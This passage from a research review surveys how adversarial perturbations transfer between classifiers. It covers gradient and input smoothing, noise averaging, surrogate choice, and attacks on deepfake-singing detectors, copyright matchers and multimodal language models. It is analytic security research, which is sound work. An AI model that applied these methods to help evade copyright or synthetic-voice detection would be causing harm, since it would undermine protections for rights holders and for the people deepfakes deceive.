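Awad and colleagues allowed changes of up to 16 levels per pixel, which may exaggerate transfer. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* warns that perturbations this large can simply damage the picture for every model. Projected gradient descent on an ordinary network fooled other ordinary networks on 6.2% of pictures. The same attack on an adversarially trained network of a different design fooled ordinary networks on 78.5%. Both attacks had the same 16-level limit, so the size of the perturbation can't be the only reason for the gap. The robust surrogate may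 have directed the changes at parts of the picture that all models use, which would work just as well for an attacker who only wants to cause an error.

With a limit of 4 levels, transfer was much weaker. Perturbations made on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a common image network, fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 5.6% of pictures. Perturbations made on the ordinary network fooled the adversarially trained one on only 0.4%. An identical design therefore doesn't guarantee transfer if the training differs. This is consistent with Mamede and colleagues, who found a large effect of shared design among detectors that had all received ordinary training.

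Djilani and colleagues likewise found that a strong attack can fail when the surrogate and target differ in robustness. One leading transfer method fooled an ordinary network on 87.39% of images but an adversarially trained one on only 2.17%. Using robust models as surrogates raised success against robust targets by an average of only 6.49 percentage points across the attacks they tried, so a robust surrogate does not guarantee success against a robust target.

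A surrogate may also need to imitate any processing that the target applies before classification. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* compares surrogates for attacking purifiers, which try to clean a picture before it is classified. Five of the targets used diffusion, a technique that removes noise with an image-generating network. Perturbations succeeded against these five on an average of 73% of pictures when the surrogate included a simple diffusion purifier, and 17% when it included an averaging filter instead. In both cases the attacker had the target's exact classifier, which someone attacking a closed system would not have.

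## Is there evidence that smoothing improves transfer?

Saadatpanah and colleagues expected their smoothing layer to help perturbations transfer, but they did not run the attack without it. A direct test would be to attack the same songs with and without the layer, under the same perturbation budget, and compare how many altered songs the target fails to recognize. Researchers have made similar comparisons on image classifiers with several related forms of smoothing. Smoothing often raised the success rate, sometimes by 20 percentage points or more, but against some targets it made no difference or lowered it.

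### When smoothing should help

A small example shows why smoothing could either help or hurt transfer. Suppose an input has four samples and the surrogate's gradient is (3, −1, 3, −1). This is the sum of a steady part, (1, 1, 1, 1), and a rapidly alternating part, (2, −2, 2, −2). A filter with weights 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, wrapping around at the ends, removes the alternating part and leaves (1, 1, 1, 1).

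An attacker can build two perturbations with the same ℓ2 norm, one from the original gradient and one from the smoothed gradient. If the target has the same gradient as the surrogate, the smoothed perturbation has 45% of the effect of the original. If the target's gradient is (1, 1, 1, 1), the smoothed perturbation has 2.2 times the effect of the original. If the target's gradient is (1, −1, 1, −1), the smoothed perturbation has no effect.

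Smoothing should therefore help when the rapid variations in the surrogate's gradient are peculiar to the surrogate, and hurt when the target shares them.

### Averaging the loss over noise

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, suspected that much of a network's gradient is local noise that other networks don't share. To suppress it, they replaced the loss at a single point with its average over random noise:

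J_σ(x) = E[J(x + ξ)]

Here ξ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ at every pixel, and E stands for the average over many draws. In each round, the attacker adds m different draws of noise to the altered picture and averages the gradients:

G = (1/m) · Σ ∇J(x + δ + ξᵢ)

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(G), −ε, ε)

Apart from the averaging, this is ordinary projected gradient descent.

Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by measuring the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the target's, which the first-order formula links to transfer. Across 5,000 images and two pairs of networks, averaging the gradient over noisy copies of each image raised the cosine, and using more copies raised it further. For one image, they also split the surrogate's gradient into its averaged part and the remainder. A small step along either part fooled the surrogate. A small step along the averaged part also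 fooled the target, but even a large step along the remainder did not.

In the main comparison, the ordinary and averaged attacks each computed 100 gradients per picture. The ordinary attack used one in each of 100 rounds, while the averaged attack used 20 in each of 5 rounds. With pixel changes of at most 15 levels out of 255, averaging raised the success rate for all 20 pairs of ImageNet networks, and the mean rose from 47% to 72%. For perturbations made on DenseNet-121 and tested on ResNet-152, the rate rose from 50.1% to 80.6%.

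Averaging barely helped when the surrogate was poor. In an experiment with small photographs, LeNet, a small early network, classified only 77% of the test pictures correctly. Perturbations computed using LeNet fooled a better network 30.8% of the time without averaging and 31.7% with it. Averaging may therefore do little for the copyright attack, whose surrogate is probably much cruder than the commercial systems.

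The amount of noise also matters, and the best σ was about 15 levels for one surrogate and 20 for another. Too little noise leaves the local fluctuations in place, while too much makes the average depend on images far from the one being attacked. An attacker who sees no output from the target would have to guess the right amount or tune it on other models.

Wu and colleagues also found that perturbations made with averaging were more likely to survive rotation, blurring, added noise and JPEG compression, although the attack had accounted only for noise. A similar benefit would be useful in audio, where a service may compress an upload before checking it.

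Yun, Weingarten and colleagues (2024), in *The Ultimate Combo*, proved that averaging over noise limits how quickly the gradient can change. Suppose the loss changes by at most I for each unit of distance. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, the averaged gradient changes by at most

I · √(2/π) ≈ 0.8 · I

for each unit of distance, and more noise lowers the limit. The loss |x| is a simple example. Its gradient jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. After averaging, the gradient rises gradually instead, and its slope at zero is exactly √(2/π). Doubling the standard deviation of the noise halves that slope.

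The theorem is about gradients and doesn't prove that perturbations will transfer. Yun and colleagues looked for a connection by measuring how similar the gradients were from one round of an attack to the next. Attacks with more similar gradients tended to transfer better. The attack with added Gaussian noise had the most similar gradients but transferred slightly worse than one that combined several kinds of image alteration, so smoothness was not the only factor.

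Some alterations helped without adding noise. Yun and colleagues added greyscale copies to a standard attack that shifts, resizes and dims its copies of the picture, and the average success rate rose from 81.8% to 87.0%. The theorem doesn't cover greyscale conversion, and the gain may have come from variety among the copies instead of smoother gradients.

### Flat regions of the loss surface

Averaging over noise steers the attack towards flat regions of the loss surface, where a perturbation still works after small changes. Such a perturbation may also work on the target despite the differences between the target and the surrogate.

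Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, turned this intuition into a mathematical bound. They define an attack's risk R as its expected loss over a collection of models, with a higher risk meaning a less successful attack. In simplified form, the bound is

target risk ≤ surrogate risk + sharpness + mismatch + sampling error

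The surrogate risk is the average over the models that the attacker actually has. Sharpness is the most that this risk can rise within a distance ρ of the altered picture:

max over ‖e‖₂ ≤ ρ of R(x + δ + e) − R(x + δ)

The mismatch measures how differently surrogates and targets respond to perturbations that work on the surrogates. The sampling error falls as the number of surrogates grows. The bound therefore supports both finding flat regions and using surrogates that together resemble the likely targets.

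The bound is far less useful for predicting whether a particular attack will work, because the attacker doesn't know the mismatch and the sampling error can be very large. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, ten surrogates and a ρ equal to the cap on each pixel, the sampling error is about 54, but the risk can't exceed 1 if the loss lies between 0 and 1. A larger ρ reduces the sampling error but can only increase the sharpness. With a single surrogate, as in the copyright attack, the formula divides by zero and gives no bound.

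Flatness can also be misleading. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, compare two measures of it: the largest change in the loss within a small radius, and the largest gradient within that radius. They argue that an attack guided by the first can get stuck in a poor region if the radius is too small. An attack guided by the second can settle on a small plateau surrounded by steep drops, which they call deceptive flatness. A slightly different model may have a drop where the surrogate has the plateau. They therefore minimise a weighted sum of the two measures, and report that the resulting attack transferred better than six earlier ones.

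The smoothing layer in the copyright attack creates an extreme form of this problem. The surrogate's loss is perfectly flat along the frequencies that this layer filters out, but a target without the same filter may respond strongly to them. Flatness caused by the filter is therefore not evidence that a perturbation will transfer.

### Filtering the gradient

The gradient filter of Dong and colleagues is closer to the smoothing layer, since it also averages neighbouring values with a fixed kernel. It is a shortcut for attacking many shifted copies of a picture at once, which means raising the weighted sum

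Σ wᵢⱼ · J(Tᵢⱼ(x + δ), y)

where Tᵢⱼ shifts the picture by i pixels in one direction and j in the other. For the exact gradient, the attacker would shift the gradient of each copy back and add them up with the weights wᵢⱼ. With the unshifted picture's gradient in place of all the others, the sum becomes

W ∗ ∇J(x + δ, y)

which is a single gradient smoothed by a kernel W made of the weights.

This derivation justifies the filter only if the gradient stays at the same pixels when the picture shifts. Dong and colleagues supported that approximation by checking that small shifts barely change the network's loss. But if shifts did not change the loss at all, the gradient would move with the picture. Shifting the gradients back would then line them up exactly, and their weighted sum would be the original gradient with no smoothing. The filter may therefore work for another reason, such as removing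 fine detail that other models don't share.

Dong and colleagues compared a uniform kernel with two that taper, one linear and one Gaussian. They made perturbations on an ordinary Inception-v3 network and tested them on an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet. Their strongest attack succeeded on 25.6% of images with the uniform kernel, 34.9% with the linear kernel and 37.4% with the Gaussian. The Hann kernel also tapers, so this result gives some support for choosing it over a uniform kernel. Success against five defended models rose as the Gaussian kernel widened to about 15 pixels, then levelled off.

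The main experiments used eight defended targets, including adversarially trained networks and systems that denoise, resize or compress a picture before classifying it. The table gives average success rates for perturbations made using four ordinary networks together. With momentum, each step also uses the gradients from earlier steps.

| Attack | ℓ∞ budget, no filter | ℓ∞ budget, filter | ℓ2 budget, no filter | ℓ2 budget, filter |
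|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 21% | 36% | 21% | 22% |
| Momentum | 46% | 73% | 36% | 54% |
| Momentum and random resizing | 62% | 82% | 50% | 62% |

The filter helped much more under the ℓ∞ budget than under the ℓ2 budget, where it made almost no difference to the single-step attack. A likely reason is the sign step, which moves every pixel by the same amount under an ℓ∞ budget, so pixels with tiny, erratic gradients change as much as pixels that matter. Filtering first makes the gradient signs of neighbouring pixels agree more often. An ℓ2 attack usually keeps the relative sizes of the gradients, so it has less of this problem. The copyright attack has an ℓ∞ cap and uses Adam, whose first step is also a sign step, so it may benefit in the same way.

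Against ordinary networks, Dong and colleagues used a narrower, 7-pixel kernel. The filter raised the success rate in 54 of 60 comparisons, lowered it in five and left one unchanged. Two of the six networks accounted for most of the improvement, with gains of 8 to 15 percentage points. On the other four, the change was usually less than 6 points, and the largest drop was 3.9 points.

These are the closest results to a test of the smoothing layer, but the two methods are not the same. With a kernel h in front of the surrogate, the attacker's gradient is

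h ∗ ∇J, taken at h ∗ (x + δ)

With a gradient filter that uses the same kernel, it is

h ∗ ∇J, taken at x + δ

Both methods smooth the gradient in the same way, as the chain rule showed for the Hann layer, but they give the surrogate different inputs. If the loss were linear, the updates would still be identical because the gradient would be the same everywhere, but a peak-based loss is far from linear. The input filter weakens the song's high frequencies before the surrogate detects peaks, so some peaks may disappear and weaker ones nearby may take their place, whereas a gradient filter leaves the detected peaks unchanged.

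The input filter also forces the attacker to use a larger perturbation to move a peak inside the surrogate. The larger perturbation could make the attack look stronger on the target regardless of which frequencies transfer, so a fair comparison would have to hold the final loudness constant.

Gradient filters remain in use against much newer systems. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, attacked multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures as well as text. Their targeted attack alters one picture so that the model describes it as if it were another. Before each step, they split the gradient into frequencies and multiply each one by

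(1 − d)^p

where d runs from 0 for the lowest frequency to 1 for the highest. With p = 1, a frequency halfway up keeps half its strength, and with p = 2 it keeps a quarter. This filter weakens high frequencies gradually, whereas the Hann kernel removes some frequencies completely.

Yuan and colleagues used three open image encoders to make perturbations for 1,000 pairs of pictures, then tested them on 15 models. The success rate was higher than that of the best earlier attack by 12.3 percentage points on Claude Opus 4.6 and 10.0 points on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The whole gain can't be attributed to the filter, which suppresses fine detail in the gradient, because the new attack also uses a different loss. That loss compares rapid variations in the features the encoder computes from different patches of the picture.

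### Smoothing the perturbation

Some attacks apply the filter to the altered picture or the perturbation itself. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2019) trained a generator, a neural network that alters any picture it receives, to fool an ordinary Inception-v3 network. One version of the attack smoothed the generator's output with a Gaussian kernel three pixels wide and then clipped it to within 16 levels of the original picture. The paper tested the attack on three other ordinary networks and three adversarially trained ones, and the table averages the results over each group.

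| Generator's training pictures | Targets | No smoothing | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | ordinary | 99.5% | 96.6% |
| Paintings | adversarially trained | 69.6% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet | ordinary | 98.2% | 92.6% |
| ImageNet | adversarially trained | 50.8% | 75.3% |

The pattern fits the four-sample example if, as Awad and colleagues suggested, ordinary networks rely on fine texture and adversarially trained ones on larger shapes. The way the generator's perturbations changed during training is also consistent with this. Early in training, they were smoother and worked better against adversarially trained networks. Later, they developed strong local patterns, which made them more effective against ordinary networks and less effective against adversarially trained ones.

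The losses against ordinary networks call for some caution, because the attack already succeeded almost every time without smoothing and had hardly any room to improve. The filter also blurred the whole output image, altering details of the original as well as the generator's changes. Still, the losses were real, and kernels wider than three pixels weakened the attack against both kinds of network.

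Dabouei and colleagues measured more directly how much smoothing hinders an attack. Their method approximates a network's decision boundary, then moves the input to it in a smoothed direction instead of the shortest one. On ResNet-101, a Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of two pixels roughly doubled the ℓ2 norm needed to fool the network. With heavier smoothing, the attack still fooled the networks on every ImageNet picture at a standard deviation of about 19 pixels, but on only 20% at about 165.

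With all perturbations scaled to the same ℓ∞ limit of 16 levels, smoothing improved transfer even between ordinary networks. Perturbations made on VGG16 fooled ResNet-101 on 12.6% of pictures without smoothing and 20.7% when smoothed with a standard deviation of 10 pixels. For Inception-v3, the figures were 8.9% and 15.3%. Smoothing also raised the success rate from ResNet-101 to VGG16, from 15.2% to 19.9%.

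This seems to contradict Naseer and colleagues, who found that smoothing made attacks on ordinary networks less successful. One difference is the starting point. An attack that succeeds on 12.6% of pictures has far more room to improve than one that succeeds on 99%. The ℓ∞ limit may also favour smooth perturbations. An unsmoothed perturbation can reach the limit at a few pixels and stay small elsewhere, while a smooth one tends to spread its changes more evenly. The smooth perturbation could therefore contain more energy at the same limit, which may explain part of the improvement.

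Dabouei and colleagues also tested universal perturbations, which are single patterns meant to work on any picture. For patterns made on VGG16, smoothing with a standard deviation of 5 pixels worked best on three of the four targets. On ResNet-101, for example, the success rate rose from 64.8% without smoothing to 69.9% at 5 pixels, then fell to 68.7% at 10. On the fourth target, Inception-v3, the success rate was still rising at 10.

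Smooth perturbations did particularly well against defences built for rougher ones. Against a small network with adversarial training, the success rate rose from 15.6% without smoothing to 58.6% at a standard deviation of 1 pixel and 78.0% at 5 pixels. Some of this increase must come from larger perturbations, because Dabouei and colleagues did not hold them to a common size limit here. When they trained a network on perturbations smoothed at 1 pixel, attacks with the same smoothing succeeded only 11.5% of the time, but those smoothed at 5 pixels still succeeded 53.4% of the time. A defence trained on one degree of smoothness may therefore offer little protection against another.

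### From pictures to recordings

These experiments all used images, and the earlier audio experiments with filters did not measure whether a filter improves transfer to an unknown system. Yakura and Sakuma filtered their perturbations so that they would survive being played through loudspeakers and recorded by microphones. In the experiments with *Dompteur*, the attacker had full access to the speech recogniser.

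The image results suggest that smoothing would help most if the copyright detector discards or ignores fine detail, for example by downsampling uploads to 8,000 samples a second. Neural fingerprints trained on noisy and compressed music may also rely less on fragile details, though ordinary noise differs from a calculated perturbation.

Heavy smoothing may work less well against peak-based audio matchers than against image classifiers. A broad, low-frequency pattern can change an image classifier's label even if it leaves the picture's fine details alone, but a peak-based matcher may still identify a song from the higher-frequency peaks that a wide filter leaves in place. The best filter width would therefore depend on which frequencies the target uses, which an attacker usually doesn't know.

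## Do perturbations transfer between classifiers of sounds, music and synthetic voices?

Transfer rates between audio classifiers range from almost zero to more than 90%. The highest rates are between detectors of synthetic singing that build on similar pretrained networks. The lowest occur with very quiet perturbations, or with a surrogate that was poor at part of the target's task. The experiments use different budgets and count success differently, so their rates aren't directly comparable.

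### Sound events

Sound event classifiers label everyday sounds such as gunshots, telephones and flutes. In *Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification*, Subramanian, Benetos and colleagues (2019) attacked five neural networks trained on the same 41-label dataset. One was a plain convolutional network, one added recurrent layers and one added gated layers. The other two were DenseNets, in which each layer passes on its input along with its output.

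Four of the networks took a mel spectrogram as input. A mel spectrogram groups frequencies into bands that are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, roughly as human hearing does. The fifth network, one of the DenseNets, took the raw audio samples.

With full access to a network, two standard untargeted attacks fooled it on nearly all of 246 recordings. The perturbations were extremely quiet, with average signal-to-noise ratios between 42 and 56 dB. They rarely transferred to other networks: the highest transfer rate for any pair was 10%, and the raw-audio DenseNet made only one error in nearly 2,000 attempts. Subramanian and colleagues' description of the attacks as "very effective across the different models" therefore holds only for perturbations computed on the network under attack.

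A 2020 follow-up by Subramanian, Pankajakshan and colleagues, *A Study on the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification*, used the plain convolutional network as the surrogate and the other four as targets. For each recording, they chose a wrong label at random and ran the attack until the surrogate gave that label up to 95% confidence. These perturbations were much louder, with an average ratio of about 29 dB. The table compares the two studies for this surrogate.

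| Target | 2019: any error | 2020: any error | 2020: the chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 5.9% | 41.4% | 23.6% |
| Gated network | 6.3% | 43.9% | 30.6% |
| DenseNet, spectrogram | 0.2% | 8.9% | 0.2% |
| DenseNet, raw audio | 0% | 4.5% | 0.2% |

In 2019 the surrogate's perturbations had an average signal-to-perturbation ratio of 52 dB, so the later ones were about 14 times as large in amplitude. Their greater loudness probably explains much of the increase in transfer. The later attack also aimed for a confident error instead of stopping at the first error, an approach Demontis and colleagues recommend for transfer.

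The low rates on the DenseNets may not reflect transfer at all. In the 2019 study, white noise at 20 dB caused errors 21% of the time on average across the five networks. Noise at 29 dB would cause fewer errors, but perhaps enough to account for rates of 4.5% or 8.9%. Neither study tested noise at that level.

Subramanian and colleagues conclude that perturbations transfer much as they do between image classifiers when the two models transform the recording in the same way, but hardly transfer otherwise. The spectrogram DenseNet used the same 64 mel bands and frame length as the surrogate, but it started a new frame four times as often and had a different architecture, so the experiment can't show which difference stopped the transfer.

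The 2019 results complicate the explanation further. Perturbations made for the raw-audio DenseNet fooled the three convolutional networks more often (2% to 3% of the time) than those made for the spectrogram DenseNet (about 1%), even though the spectrogram DenseNet's input was more like that of the three networks. The raw-audio perturbations were at least 10 dB louder, which may have mattered more than the type of input.

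The surrogate and the two convolutional targets rescaled their inputs using the mean and spread of the training set. When the follow-up removed this preprocessing step from the surrogate, transfer rates fell by only 2 to 3 percentage points.

In the follow-up, knowledge distillation did not help much either. This method trains a surrogate to reproduce the probabilities that the target model gives each label. Against a closed system, an attacker would need many queries to collect those probabilities. Distilling the spectrogram DenseNet raised the transfer rate to it from 8.9% to 12.2%. Distilling the recurrent network left its rate at 41.4%, but the share of attacks that reached the chosen label fell from 23.6% to 9.2%. The distilled surrogates also trained without blended pairs of recordings, which may have contributed to the fall.

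The averages conceal some learning about particular sounds. For flute recordings, distillation raised the transfer rate to the spectrogram DenseNet from 34% to 57%.

### MFCCs and other input representations

Many audio classifiers use mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), which describe the broad shape of a frame's spectrum in a few numbers. The program computes a mel spectrogram, takes the logarithm of the energy in each band, and applies a cosine transform across the bands:

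cₘ = Σ log(E_b) · cos(πm(b + ½)/B)

where E_b is the energy in band b, and the sum runs over the B bands from 0 to B − 1. The program usually keeps only the first 13 to 40 coefficients.

Suppose a frame has four bands with log energies of 3, 1, 3 and 1. The four coefficients are 8, 1.08, 0 and 2.61. If the program discards the last one, the remaining three describe a spectrum of about 2.5, 2.2, 1.8 and 1.5, which slopes gently instead of alternating between bands. Discarding the higher coefficients smooths the spectrum across frequency, whereas the Hann filter in the copyright attack smooths the waveform over time.

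Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2022), in *From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models*, compared MFCCs with ordinary spectrograms and wavelet representations, which use short pulses of different widths instead of the Fourier transform's long waves. They trained three image-recognition networks on each type of input, using three collections of environmental sounds. They then measured how often perturbations made for one network fooled another, averaging the rates over several attacks and budgets.

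| Input | Average transfer | Best accuracy of the main network on the three collections |
|---|---|---|
| MFCC | 58% | 70% to 73% |
| Fourier spectrogram | 62% | 84% to 92% |
| Wavelet | 69% | 86% to 95% |

MFCCs had a lower transfer rate than Fourier spectrograms in 14 of 18 direct comparisons. Esmaeilpour and colleagues suggest that perturbations transfer more with spectrograms because spectrograms contain more information. They recommend MFCCs for limiting transfer, but the reduction of about 4 percentage points is small compared with the loss of accuracy.

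In this experiment, the surrogate and target always used the same type of input, and the attacker altered the spectrogram or MFCC grid directly. An attacker who uploads an audio file has to find samples that produce the desired grid, and the target may still compute a different grid from them. The results show that perturbations can transfer between quite different architectures when the input types match.

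Esmaeilpour and colleagues also attacked networks that take raw audio, reducing their performance by 30% on average. Multiplying an altered recording by a small random number, which changes only its volume, restored the correct label. Perturbations that fragile would be unlikely to transfer to another model.

### Music

Transfer between music classifiers has been studied less. The black-box version of MAIA, the music attack by Liu and colleagues, succeeded on 80.1% of recordings against the cover-song model and 77.9% against the genre model. But it queried the target up to 1,000 times per recording, and the paper does not test transfer.

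The attack first silences short stretches of a song to find which ones affect the target model's output most. A generative model then fills those stretches with new audio, and a search algorithm uses the target's outputs to choose among many versions. This shows that someone with query access can alter a song to fool the target, but not whether the altered song would also fool a second model.

For music, the main evidence on transfer therefore remains the copyright attack on AudioTag and YouTube, and the finding that perturbations made for CLAP did not fool Chromaprint.

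### Detectors of synthetic singing

Perturbations transfer much more often between detectors that decide whether a singing voice is real or computer-generated. Many start from a self-supervised encoder, a network pretrained on unlabelled audio to produce features that other systems can reuse. The developer adds a small classifier, called a head, and trains the two together on real and synthetic singing.

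In *Escaping the Linearity Trap*, Liao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 24 target classifiers by pairing each of eight encoders, drawn from four families, with each of three heads. Their attack, MARS, used two surrogates with a simpler head, trained on a different part of the same dataset. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, MARS made the targets accept an average of 89.36% of the synthetic recordings they had previously caught, with rates for individual targets between 55% and 99%. The best earlier attack in the comparison averaged 76.28%, and ordinary projected gradient descent 49%.

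The perturbations were not very intrusive. Twenty listeners with a background in music heard no artefacts in 85% of altered clips played alone. When they could compare a clip with the original, they found no difference in 75% of cases.

The comparison also includes a rare audio test of smoothing, in which Liao and colleagues adapted Dong and colleagues' gradient filter from images to waveforms. The filter raised the average success rate from 49% to 71% and beat ordinary projected gradient descent on 23 of the 24 targets, with the same budget and number of steps. This supports the idea behind Saadatpanah and colleagues' smoothing layer, though the filter acts only on the gradient. Liao and colleagues do not give the filter's width. An attack that applied random transformations to the recording did slightly better, at 73%, so smoothing is one of several ways to improve transfer.

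The experiment has no random-noise baseline. Liao and colleagues found that compressing or resampling the altered recordings sometimes increased the success rate. They suggest that this processing removed traces of synthesis. Noise at the same loudness might also hide some of those traces, so part of the 89% could come from general damage to the recording.

### The linearity trap

Liao and colleagues argue that ordinary attacks transfer poorly between detectors of synthetic singing because training an encoder for this task makes it highly sensitive to certain artefacts. The surrogate's gradient then points mainly in the directions it is sensitive to, which may be particular to that surrogate. Following the gradient fools the surrogate quickly but may leave enough evidence for another detector to identify the singing as synthetic. Liao and colleagues call this problem the linearity trap.

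MARS moves the recording away from the features that the trained surrogate associates with synthetic singing. To preserve the content, it also keeps the recording close to its original features in an encoder that has not learned to detect fakes. Before each update, the attack takes an exploratory step sideways and computes the gradient there, which is meant to keep it off the direct path.

The evidence is stronger for the combined aims than for the sideways step. On one of the three heads, removing the step reduced the average success rate only from 86.73% to 85.69%, while replacing it with a random step reduced the rate to 75.18%.

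A separate baseline with the same two aims but no sideways step averaged only 61% on the same head. Liao and colleagues don't explain why it did so much worse than MARS with the step removed. Other implementation details may matter more than the step.

They also measured the conflict between the two aims as the cosine between their gradients, where a more negative value means more conflict. MARS had the least conflict, at −0.197. However, conflict doesn't reliably predict transfer, because the baseline with both aims had less conflict than two older attacks (−0.228 against −0.373 and −0.418) but transferred less well than either.

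### Choosing several surrogates

The choice of surrogates had a larger effect. When the surrogates were two sizes of the WavLM encoder, the perturbations succeeded only 57.10% of the time against a detector built on a large multilingual encoder from the wav2vec 2.0 family. Liao and colleagues conclude that the attack had overfitted to features that the two WavLM models share.

The best pair combined a small wav2vec 2.0 encoder with a large WavLM. The wav2vec 2.0 encoder was trained to distinguish the correct features of a hidden stretch of audio from decoys, and WavLM was trained to predict the content of hidden stretches. But combining different families did not always help. The multilingual wav2vec 2.0 encoder and a WavLM trained mostly on English worked poorly together, apparently because their gradients pushed the perturbation in conflicting directions.

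A third surrogate raised the success rate only slightly, probably because its gradient largely repeated information from the first two. In the idealised calculation, by contrast, the gradients are perpendicular and every new surrogate brings the combined gradient closer to the target's.

The attack also worked on encoder families that were absent from the surrogates. It averaged 90.38% on the two families used in the surrogates and 88.34% on the two unseen ones, HuBERT (83.12%) and UniSpeech (93.56%). The unseen families may not have been very different from the surrogates, since HuBERT and WavLM both learn by predicting hidden stretches of audio.

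### Detectors of synthetic speech and backgrounds

Transfer was much weaker in *MixedTruth*, which tested TruMix, a detector that checks separately whether the speech and the background sound in a recording are real and outputs one of eight possible verdicts. The surrogate was a WavLM encoder trained on the same data as TruMix, which also contains a WavLM encoder. The attacker wanted TruMix to classify everything in the recording as real.

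With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.002, transfer attacks using projected gradient descent succeeded on 12.58% of recordings, compared with 95.38% for a white-box attack with the same budget. The transfer rate depended heavily on the background.

| Original recording | Reached the wanted verdict |
|---|---|
| Synthetic speech, real background | 25.40% |
| Synthetic speech alone | 23.10% |
| Real speech, synthetic background | 0.90% |
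| Synthetic speech, synthetic background | 0.90% |

The surrogate was poor at telling real backgrounds from synthetic ones. At the threshold where it made both kinds of mistake equally often, its error rate was 38.6%, compared with 12.9% for speech and 50% for guessing. It therefore had little useful gradient for disguising one kind of background as the other. Having the target's training data and a related encoder did not make up for this.

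*MixedTruth* also reports that only 1.13% of attacks produced a usable recording, with the words and the speaker's voice largely intact. This figure may be too low, because the test compared a speech recogniser's output with the true transcript and so counted the recogniser's ordinary mistakes as damage from the attack. Even extremely quiet white-box perturbations, at 45 dB, scored an average of only 61% for preserved words. Liao and colleagues instead compared transcripts from before and after their attack. Fewer than 2% of the words differed, although their perturbations were louder.

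### Audio in multimodal models

Some newer models answer questions about video using both the soundtrack and the picture. In *SoundBreak*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) attacked three of these models by changing only the audio. They computed a single perturbation to add to many recordings, rather than a separate one for each.

The most effective single method pushed the audio encoder's features away from those of the clean recording. With full access to the model, it changed 89.12% of the answers that had been correct on a set of questions about general videos. The same perturbation changed only 12.92% when it was tested on the same model with new material, a set of questions about musical performances.

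Hussain and colleagues report that transfer to other models and encoders was also limited. A perturbation that disrupts one encoder's features may not disrupt another's, because separately trained encoders can represent the same sound differently. The models could also answer some questions from the picture, so even a badly distorted soundtrack might not change the answer.

### Whether classifiers use the same frequencies

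If two classifiers rely on different parts of a recording, an attack that removes the evidence used by one may leave the other unaffected. Kelly and Chockler (2026), in *If It's Good Enough for You, It's Good Enough for Me*, examined this without computing adversarial perturbations. For each recording, they looked for a minimal set of frequencies that was enough for one model to give the same label with at least half its original confidence. They then gave this reduced recording to other models trained for the same task.

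For each model that supplied the reduced recordings, the table shows the average rate at which the other models agreed on the label. The last column gives the rate expected from choosing labels at random.

| Task | Models | Agreement | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion in speech | 5 | 11% to 25% | about 14% |
| Music genre | 5 | 20% to 29% | 10% |
| Synthetic speech, dataset used in training | 3 | 30% to 83% | 50% |
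| Synthetic speech, other recordings | 3 | 36% to 55% | 50% |

The genre models agreed two to three times as often as they would by chance, so they shared some cues. For emotion, agreement was close to chance. Kelly and Chockler conclude that the number of labels doesn't explain the differences, since emotion had fewer labels than genre but lower agreement. The number of labels still affects how to read the results, because 30% agreement is high for ten genres but worse than guessing when the only answers are real and synthetic.

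Agreement can also be one-sided. One detector of synthetic speech accepted 88% of the reduced recordings from a second detector, but the second accepted only 25% of those from the first. Both detectors started from wav2vec 2.0 and were trained on the same dataset. If perturbations behave similarly, swapping the surrogate and the target could greatly change the result. Kelly and Chockler suggest a possible connection with adversarial transfer but did not test it.

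### What separates the successes from the failures

Transfer depends heavily on the perturbation budget. Liao and colleagues found that success rose steeply between budgets of 0.001 and 0.005 and changed little above 0.01. *MixedTruth* used 0.002, which is 14 dB quieter than 0.01, so a louder attack might have transferred better. The perturbations in the first study of sound events were very quiet, which may also be why they failed.

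The effect of the input representation is less certain. In the sound-event experiments, perturbations transferred poorly when the surrogate and target used different input representations, but their architectures differed too. A more controlled test would train the same network on two kinds of input, use equally loud perturbations and include random noise for comparison. A mismatch probably still puts the attacker at a disadvantage, because the target may discard or rearrange information that the surrogate used.

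Perturbations sometimes transfer better when the surrogate and target share an encoder. MARS succeeded nearly 100% of the time against singing detectors that used a public encoder unchanged or lightly retrained. Heavier retraining may move an encoder further from the version that an attacker can download. But sharing an encoder family was not enough for transfer in *MixedTruth*, and MARS worked almost as well on unseen families as on familiar ones. The surrogate also has to be good at telling apart the classes that the attacker wants the target to confuse.

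The number of labels matters mainly because it changes what counts as success. Attacks in *MixedTruth* had to produce one specific label out of eight, and in the 2020 study of sound events, many attacks that caused an error did not produce the chosen label. An attack only has to cause an error to evade copyright detection or fool a two-label detector of synthetic singing. The singing detectors are therefore a better guide to copyright evasion in this respect, but they share pretrained encoders with the surrogates, and a commercial fingerprint matcher may not.

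## Why is transfer between speech recognisers so uneven?

In experiments, transfer between speech recognisers has ranged from complete failure to complete success. In 2020, none of more than 250,000 altered recordings fooled a second copy of the recogniser that the attackers had used as their surrogate. In 2024, another team made four commercial services transcribe all ten of its chosen commands without querying the services first. The two attacks altered different kinds of audio, used different surrogates and targeted different generations of recogniser.

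### Copies of one recogniser

Abdullah and colleagues report the failure in an appendix to their review. They trained nine copies of DeepSpeech, an open-source recurrent speech recogniser, on the same audiobook recordings with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which determines the network's starting weights. They then trained copies with the same seed to represent an attacker who knows everything about the target's training.

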